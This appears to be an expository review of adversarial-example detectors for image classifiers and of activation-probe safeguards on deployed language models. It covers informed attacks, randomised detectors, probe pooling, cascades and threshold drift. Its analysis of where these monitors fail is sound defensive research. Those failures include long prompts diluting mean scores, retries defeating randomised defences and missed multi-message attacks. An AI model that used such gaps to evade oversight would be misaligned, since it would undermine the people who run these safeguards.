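Most of the detection rates so far come from uninformed attacks, which are designed to fool only the classifier. An informed attacker knows both models and looks for an altered image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector passes. The survey *Adversarial Examples* describes an early detector on hidden layers whose inventors tested it against a "static" adversary, who could see only the classifier, and a "dynamic" one, who could see both models.

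### Why an uninformed test says little

Suppose a photograph of a cat has 10,000 altered versions, all within the permitted size of change, that the classifier labels "truck", and a detector catches 9,900 of them. An attacker who doesn't take the detector into account will probably produce a version it catches, but one who knows the detector needs to find only one of the 100 it misses.

Let D(x') be 1 if the detector catches the altered image x' and 0 if it doesn't. An uninformed test measures the average of D over the images that one attack happens to produce. The informed attacker's result depends on

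min D(x'), over all permitted x' that fool the classifier.

In the example the average is 0.99 and the minimum is 0. Nobody can check every permitted image, so even a test by an attacker who knows the detector gives only an upper limit on how well it holds up, and a better attack may lower that limit. Random testing is no substitute for such an attack because it can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

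Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because its design may not stay secret. They call resistance to attackers who are unaware of the defence a bare minimum, which doesn't show whether it would stop attackers who know about it. Early detectors that used activations or output scores lost most of their ability to detect attacks when tested against attackers who knew how they worked.

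### Simple detectors under direct attack

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested five detectors for a ResNet-18, each against an attack aimed at that detector's own score. The five included a logistic regression on activations and a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and each test used 1,000 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. The table gives the AUROC and then the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%, averaged over three training runs.

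| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 / 0.0% | 0.08 / 0.0% | 0.37 / 0.0% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.01 / 0.0% | 0.16 / 1.4% | 0.12 / 0.2% |
| Energy | 0.02 / 0.6% | 0.07 / 2.4% | 0.01 / 0.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.03 / 0.5% | 0.09 / 2.3% | 0.02 / 0.0% |
| Verifier | 0.79 / 38.8% | 0.81 / 41.7% | 0.80 / 46.9% |

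The first four detectors flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. Reversing their scores would not help, because an attacker who knows the detector would also know about the reversal.

The verifier in the last row is a second ResNet-18 that reads the image itself. It starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacked images made to fool both networks, for which it has to recover the original label. Its anomaly score is

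A(x) = 1 − q_ŷ(x),

where q_ŷ is the probability that the verifier gives to the class ŷ that the classifier predicted. It is therefore closer to a raw-sample detector than to a regression on a statistic vector, and it takes a second full network run for every image.

Most of the verifier's advantage comes from training on informed attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left these attacks out of training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The logistic regression wasn't trained on them, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with that training. It would probably have gained less, because it uses only a few statistics and so has few weights to adjust.

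The verifier's protection also depended on the type of change. A further test limited the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. At 5% false positives, the verifier caught 62% of attacked images on STL-10 but only 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on house numbers, where its AUROC was still 0.65 and 0.72, respectively.

Image size may explain part of this pattern. The new limit capped the length of the change at 3.0 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The old limit let each pixel value move by 8 levels, which gives a length of at most 1.7 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the new limit allowed considerably larger changes. STL-10 photographs have 96 by 96 pixels. If the researchers kept them at that size, as the longer running time on STL-10 suggests, the old limit allowed a length of up to 5.2 and the new one was stricter.

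### Looking for a jump between layers

Yun and colleagues take a different approach with their layer-inconsistency detector, which combines two tests that they expect to be hard to satisfy at once. They assume that an attack shifts a few layers strongly and the others hardly at all. Write the average squared change at layer k as

Δ_k = ‖h_k(x') − h_k(x)‖² / D_k,

where h_k is the layer's list of activations and D_k is their number. The assumption is that Δ_(k+1) is much larger than Δ_k at a few layers and about equal to it everywhere else.

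A detector doesn't have the original image x, so it can't compute these changes. The recovery test instead measures how badly small networks R_k, trained on clean images, reconstruct the earlier layers from the last hidden one, h_L:

e_k = ‖h_k(x) − R_k(h_L(x))‖².

As in Layer Regression, an attack that changes the late activations much more than the early ones should make this error large. The test combines the errors of n layers into

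score = (log n − H(softmax(e))) · log(average of the e_k),

where H is the entropy. The first factor is zero if all layers have the same error and close to log n if one layer's error far exceeds the rest. Four errors of 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 5 and 1, which have the same average, give 0.78.

The recovery test can't check the step from the last hidden layer to the logits. The second test covers this step by rerunning the classifier on transformed copies of the image. Yun and colleagues train the transformations on clean images so that they disturb the activations but leave the answer alone. For each copy the test computes

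log(entropy of the original answer × change in the answer / change in the activations)

and then averages over the copies. Removing the entropy from this formula lowered the second test's AUROC for PGD from 0.99 to 0.59. Much of its success therefore depends on how confident the classifier is in the attacked image, which varies with the attack.

To combine the two tests, the detector converts each score's rank among clean images into a standard normal value, then adds the squares of the two values. If the tests are independent on clean images, an alarm threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of them. An image at the 97.5th percentile on one test and the median on the other gets 1.96² = 3.84 and passes. An image at the 97.5th percentile on both gets 7.68 and raises an alarm. Because the values are squared, unusually low scores also increase the sum.

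The detector did very well against uninformed attacks. Besides the PGD and Square results given earlier, the CIFAR-10 tests produced an AUROC above 0.99 for each of the one-step attack, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks). The AUROC averaged 0.97 to 0.99 for four other networks on CIFAR-100. Its lowest value on ImageNet was 0.91, for Carlini–Wagner.

The evidence for the assumption is more mixed. Three of the five attacks produced reconstruction errors with sharp peaks at a few layers, but the errors for PGD and Square looked much like those for clean images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two attacks cause their jump at the logits. They may be right, but this makes the assumption hard to refute, because it would be supported whether or not the errors peak at some layer. Their theorem about the combined score also assumes that every attacked image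 has an extreme score on at least one test, which an informed attacker would try to prevent.

They then ran an informed attack called Orthogonal-PGD. The results are robust accuracies, which normally means the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right or the detector flags. BEYOND is the detector with the large self-supervised encoder, and DLA is an older detector trained on activations.

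| Detector | Change up to 2.55 levels, 5% false positives | Up to 8 levels, 5% false positives | Up to 8 levels, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency | 75.4% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0.0% | 28.2% |

With changes of up to 8 levels, the attack beat the layer-inconsistency detector on about two thirds of the images. Three other detectors in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 0% at the same limit and a false positive rate of 5%.

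In uninformed tests, the combined detector improved as the permitted change grew, because larger changes disturbed the layers more. Under informed attack, however, its robust accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.7% as the permitted change grew, because the attacker had more room to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. A developer who tests only with large changes from uninformed attackers could easily think they had tested the hardest case when they had tested the easiest.

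Even 33.7% is too high as an estimate of worst-case robust accuracy. When the attack took account of only one of the two tests, robust accuracy fell to about 17%, regardless of which test it was. Yun and colleagues take this as confirmation that evading one test makes it harder to evade the other. That is plausible, but an attacker who knows the detector can use whichever attack works best, and at most about 17% of images can withstand all three versions. At a 50% false positive rate, robust accuracy under the one-test attacks was 55% to 56%, little better than raising alarms by coin toss.

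These results are at least believable under Tramèr's reduction, since they would not imply a classifier more robust than any known. They also support Yun and colleagues' claim to have improved on BEYOND for changes of 8 levels, though BEYOND did better on the smaller change at 5% false positives.

### Detectors drawn at random

Fisher and colleagues argue that no fixed detector is good enough against an informed attacker. Even a detector that catches 99.9% of attacked images misses about one in a thousand. An attacker with copies of the classifier and the detector can find these missed images privately and submit only them, which reduces the real system's detection rate to zero. The researchers therefore propose drawing a new detector at random for each input, from a bank so large that no image is likely to pass every detector.

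The detectors in the bank use the fingerprints described earlier, which are averages of small random groups of activations. For each class, the stored means and variances define one bell curve for the values of fingerprint F_i on clean images and another for its values on attacked ones. If the classifier predicts class y, the detector computes

Σ_i [ log P_clean(F_i | y) − log P_attack(F_i | y) ]

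and raises an alarm when this sum, the log of the likelihood ratio, is low. Suppose a fingerprint has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones. Its term in the sum is then 0.5 − F_i. One such fingerprint is weak evidence, but 20 independent ones would catch 98% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The ImageNet results were about as good. For each class, Fisher and colleagues used 400 clean and 400 attacked images for fitting and 100 of each for testing. They sampled 100,000 groups of 50 activations and kept the best 20. At 1% false positives, the likelihood ratio detected 98.6% to 98.7% of attacked images for Inception V3, a convolutional network, and 96.5% to 96.9% for a vision transformer. The version fitted on clean images alone detected 93.6% to 97.4%.

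The test favoured the detector in some ways. It used only clean images that the classifier assigned to the right class with at least 50% confidence, which excludes many ambiguous photographs, and it used the same attacks as the fitting data. More importantly, neither attack used any knowledge of the detector. Fisher and colleagues present the experiment only as a test of feasibility. The rates also come from the 20 best fingerprints for each class, which amount to a fixed detector. A random draw from a large bank would include weaker fingerprints and probably catch less.

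Whether random draws help depends on how often different detectors miss the same images. Let m be the average miss rate and ρ the correlation between the misses of two detectors from the bank. Both miss the same image with probability m² + ρ·m·(1 − m). Dividing by m gives the chance that an image that one detector missed also passes the next random draw:

m + ρ · (1 − m).

For detectors that catch 99.9% of attacked images, m is 0.001.

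| Correlation between misses | Chance of passing the next draw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

With no correlation, the attacker learns nothing from a private check, as Fisher and colleagues want. A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the detection rate on images that have passed one check from 99.9% to 90%. With a correlation of 1, the bank is no better than a single detector.

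They acknowledge that the detectors must not be highly correlated, and try to ensure this by using fingerprints that share very few neurons. This isn't sufficient. If every pair of activations has a correlation of r, two averages of 50 activations each have a correlation of

50r / (1 + 49r),

even when they have no activation in common. For r = 0.02 this is already 0.51, because averaging removes the individual variation and leaves what the activations share. Fingerprints would be nearly independent only if the correlations between activations were close to zero or mostly cancelled out.

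Fisher and colleagues do not report a measured correlation between fingerprints, but their results give slight evidence that the fingerprints are not fully independent. If they were independent and followed the assumed normal distributions, no rule could catch more attacks than the likelihood ratio at the same false-positive rate. On the vision transformer, a simple vote among fingerprints caught 97.4% of one attack's images at 1% false positives, while the likelihood ratio caught 96.9%. Estimation errors could also explain such a small gap.

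A low correlation on ordinary attacked images would not show that the bank can withstand an informed attacker. Such an attacker would choose images to evade the whole bank, and both the miss rate and the correlation could be much higher on those images. Measuring them requires an informed attack, which Fisher and colleagues did not run.

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system, and they give randomness chosen afresh for each input as an example. But Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that such randomness helps attackers who can retry. A fixed system gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, while a randomised system may fail on a later attempt. If a randomised system handles an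 attacked image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 0.999, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

This matters most where submissions are anonymous and take little effort. A service that blocks a sender after a few alarms would stop nearly all such attempts, so a randomised detector needs some limit on retries.

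Lucas and colleagues also compared three randomised defences, all robust classifiers rather than detectors, with fixed versions of themselves on CIFAR-10. Two resisted attack about equally well in both versions. One of these two takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and the result held for it only with about five copies or more. The third defence removes noise from the image with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns, and three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that robustness does not come from randomness. The 21-point difference between fresh noise and one fixed pattern counts against this conclusion, although part of it may arise because attacks have more trouble with a changing target.

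### What a convincing test reports

To interpret a test, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew and wanted. For a randomised detector, the attacker should know the whole bank and how the system draws from it, but not what it will draw next. The attacker's goal also affects the result. The attacks in *Learning to Verify* had to make the classifier output one particular wrong class. An attacker who would accept any wrong class has more options, so the verifier might detect a smaller share of those attacks.

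The attacker's effort is harder to judge, because a high score can come from either a strong detector or a weak attack. Useful evidence includes the number of attack steps, results for several different attacks, and the share of attacks that fooled the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an attack success rate of at least 96.4% and similar detection rates for three attack methods, though all three are related. For GraphRectify, they used four informed attacks with 1 to 100 steps. Scores also depend on which images are counted. *Learning to Verify* counts only attacks that fooled the classifier, while robust accuracy normally also credits the system for attacks that failed to fool it. The verifier's 39% and the layer-inconsistency detector's 34% therefore aren't directly comparable.

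*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a detector that checks whether the outputs of different models are consistent with one another. Its AUROC fell as the attack gave more weight to keeping those outputs consistent, but was still 0.95 at a weight of 0.995. This is encouraging only if the attack still seriously damaged the outputs at that weight, because otherwise the detector had little to protect against.

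Researchers need to report the size of the change as a number with a unit, ideally with results for several sizes and more than one way of measuring size. A test that limited only the change to each pixel would have missed the verifier's collapse on CIFAR-10, which occurred under a limit on the change's overall length.

Finally, the test should give the detection rate at a stated, low false-positive rate. The verifier had an AUROC of 0.65, which is better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it detected only 2.7% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate, when random alarms would have caught 5%. The number of attacked images and training runs also matters. With 1,000 images, a detection rate of 39% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the verifier's results on CIFAR-10 varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

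## Reports from deployed language models

Anthropic and Google have tried forward-pass detectors on the language models they offer to the public. The method works on language models because they are classifiers too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, its last layer computes a logit for every token in a fixed vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, and the system picks the next token from the resulting probabilities. Every layer also produces a list of activations for each token of the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the language model stays unchanged.

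The probes in these reports mostly look for a different kind of anomaly, which is a request for dangerous help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Such a request can be ordinary English, and the model may predict each token of its answer with high confidence, so the softmax probabilities are little help in detecting it. They are more useful for spotting wrong answers, as they were with images. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence matched or beat probes at this task in all tested models above 410 million parameters. A probe can still flag a problem before the model has written anything.

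### From token scores to one decision

The developer first chooses which layers the probe will read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of the openly available Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 31 of 80. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, 2026) used a layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

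A linear probe then gives every token t a score,

s_t = w · h_t + b,

where h_t is the list of activations for that token. The probe needs one score for the whole text, and there are several ways to get it. In the table, a dangerous request of 20 tokens scores 3 on each token, and harmless text scores −1. The numbers are invented.

| Rule | Formula | Request alone | Request in the middle of 10,000 tokens |
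|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) · Σ s_t | 3 | −0.99 |
| Last token | s_T | 3 | −1 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | max_t (s_(t−9) + … + s_t) / 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest moving average | e_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · e_(t−1), then max e_t | 3 | 3 |

The request barely changes the mean score of the long text, which would be −1 if the text were harmless. The two rules that take a maximum still reflect the request, but a long text also gives them more chances of a false alarm. Suppose 1 in 100,000 harmless 10-token stretches scores above the threshold. A prompt of 200 tokens has 20 separate stretches and a 0.02% chance of a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 stretches and, if they are independent, a 59% chance.

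An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t a_t · (v · h_t), with a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_u exp(q · h_u).

The weights a_t add up to 1, so in a very long text, thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh a few important ones.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold to allow their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

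### A laboratory test on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues published their data and cost formulas, though they did not study a deployed system. Their probes flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical emergencies. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested them on six other datasets of mostly human-written text that GPT-4o had labelled.

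The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, about the same as separate language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Those classifiers are raw-sample detectors because they read the text itself. By the formulas of McKenzie and colleagues, the probe takes 16,384 operations per token and an 8-billion-parameter classifier takes 16 billion, about a million times as many. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that a provider may also want many probes at once, and tests 1,000 probes built from logical rules running side by side. A thousand attention probes would take about 16 million operations per token, or 0.01% of what Llama-3.3-70B needs to process each token.

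At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

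Training on data from the intended setting helped the probe a lot. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new datasets improved it, and with more examples it outperformed even Llama-3.3-70B used as a classifier. The language-model classifiers did not get the same extra examples, so the result shows that a probe can adapt with few examples, but not which approach would perform better with equal data.

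### A cheap probe in front of a costly classifier

Anthropic's first safeguard of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models trained on synthetic examples written to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. These classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

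Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested whether a probe could do some of this work. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The performance of a probe with the moving-average rule fell between that of two separate classifiers, which used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe with the plain mean did worse than a classifier that used 0.6%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put a probe's compute at 0.1% of the main model's, but they call that figure illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details of the model.

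They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a safety classifier. It reuses the activations from all the earlier layers, so it adds only one layer of computation, or 4.25% of the main model's total in an illustrative case. Its accuracy was close to that of a separate classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model. It may be the better trade-off where a linear probe is too weak.

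In a two-stage arrangement the first detector checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a second, more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage then costs some computation and, usually, no refusal. The average cost is

cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of inputs passed on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built two such systems. In the first, a small language model screened every exchange (a prompt with its answer) at a third of the cost of the second stage, and passed on about 10%. In the second system a probe did the screening and passed on 5.5%. If one run of the second stage costs 1 unit and all exchanges are equally long, the costs are

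- small language model first: 1/3 + 0.10 · 1 = 0.433 units
- probe first: about 0 + 0.055 · 1 = 0.055 units.

For a million exchanges, the first system uses 433,000 units of compute and the second uses 55,000, a saving of about eight times, matching the paper's figure. Most of the saving comes from removing the small model, which accounted for 77% of the first system's compute.

The probe adds so little computation that ignoring it is reasonable. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. They seem to have used the wrong dimensions for the model, since McKenzie and colleagues list more layers and more activations per layer. With those dimensions, the probe needs 667,000 operations, still 12,000 times fewer than the classifier.

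### One month of real traffic

The probe in Anthropic's system runs while the model is writing, so it has to score each position before the exchange is complete. But its training labels cover whole exchanges. If an answer turns harmful only in its second half, ordinary training would also raise the scores of the harmless first half. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and weight the training loss at each position by exp(average score). A position with an average of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with −2, so the harmless half has little influence. In harmless exchanges, the same weighting penalizes confident false alarms. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

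For exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The probe's score is worth keeping because the probe and the classifier make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to break the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

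From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real exchanges without acting on the result. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That figure counts any real attacks as well as false alarms, but if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. Most of the alarms could still be false, because real attacks would be rare.

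The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the first safeguard's 0.38%. Most of that improvement came before the probe was added. The paper also reports 0.073% for a later version of the first design and 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe. Adding the probe saved a great deal of computation but came with slightly more refusals than the two-stage system had without it. The probe by itself also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

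Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with five in 569,000 on the system without a probe. The rates are 0.005 and 0.009 per thousand, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. The compute figures are more certain. The new system needs 3.5% of the computation of the older design, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% in total to the computation of running the main model.

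### Prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several messages. For the long-text test, they placed requests among large amounts of code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed and the share of ordinary long prompts it wrongly flagged.

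| Detector | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long texts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

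The mean fails on long texts, as the invented example suggests, while the moving average detects better but raises more false alarms. The moving average had worked well for Cunningham, Peng and colleagues on biological weapons, but here it flagged 75% of harmless multi-message conversations about computer security, whose vocabulary overlaps heavily with that of attacks. A pooling rule that works for one kind of danger may need to be tested again on another.

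Training on long texts also fixed the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations of million-token prompts no longer fit in the processors' memory. The window rule worked nearly as well with only short training examples.

The window probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. It also wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, which is too many for a probe that blocks users by itself.

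Google's two-stage version accepts prompts with a probe score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a small share of prompts sent to Flash (8% in the main text, about 3% in an appendix), the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the probes now running in Gemini for users, but they give no false-positive rate for that system.

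### Thresholds after an update

Providers update their models often, and the activations a probe receives may then differ slightly from those it was trained on. This is a milder change than replacing one image classifier with another, because the new version is usually derived from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. The probes' AUROC stayed about the same on two successors of the original model, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

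If activations vary equally in all directions, a probe 35 degrees off the best direction keeps cos 35° = 82% of the separation between classes. A gap of 4 standard deviations shrinks to 3.3, and AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.990.

The threshold is more fragile. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 0.1% of them. If an update raises all scores, harmless and harmful, by half a standard deviation, AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate rises to 0.48%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that real updates also changed the false-positive rate while barely changing AUROC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. Running such prompts through the new model also revealed most of the damaging updates, while checking only how well the probe ranked inputs missed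 most of them. A provider can therefore often keep the probe's weights after an update if it also keeps a trusted set of harmless prompts for checking and resetting the threshold.

Probes can do worse on new kinds of input even if the model stays the same. The probes in the four-family study flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. For probes that predict whether an answer is correct, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that the ranking of answers itself got worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially with long answers. A new threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. Probes trained on the new tasks still did well, so the activations contained the information but its relation to correctness had changed.

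Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, can trigger a false alarm at each step. With a false-positive rate of 1% per step and independent steps, a harmless task of 30 steps has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, therefore argues for measuring alarms per task. In one of his tests, a probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 dangerous cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calls the test too small because it fell short of the minimum of 40 dangerous cases he had set beforehand. The result shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss dangerous cases at a fixed threshold, but it is weak evidence of how agent probes usually perform.

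### What companies can show about their own systems

A provider can measure things that an academic laboratory can't, such as the share of real traffic that a detector flags or passes on. Anthropic's month of figures is good evidence that a two-stage system with a probe can run with little compute and few refusals on one model's traffic. The figures don't measure how many dangerous requests got through, because nobody has labelled all the unflagged exchanges. Dangerous exchanges are rare, so reading a random sample would hardly help. The evidence on missed attacks comes from collections of attacks and from paid testers, who may behave differently from real attackers.

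Outsiders also can't repeat the measurements without the traffic, the model's activations and the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at the peer-reviewed machine-learning conference ICLR, but reviewers can normally check only the reasoning and the reported numbers, not a company's logs. Companies also choose which numbers to publish. Anthropic gives a flag rate without saying how many of the flags were false alarms. Google gives detailed test results but no rates from live use.

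When Lee, Ma, Capelli and their colleagues introduced their image detectors, they used research datasets and gave no such production figures. Kramár and colleagues trace the two-stage idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a first stage that needed little computation rejected most of the image regions and more demanding stages examined the rest. That detector shows that a cascade can save computation on images, but its stages worked from the pixels, so its results don't show how often a detector on a classifier's activations would raise false alarms in a hospital or a factory. To find out, an operator would need to run one in shadow mode on its own images and have people check the alarms, along with a sample of the images that passed.
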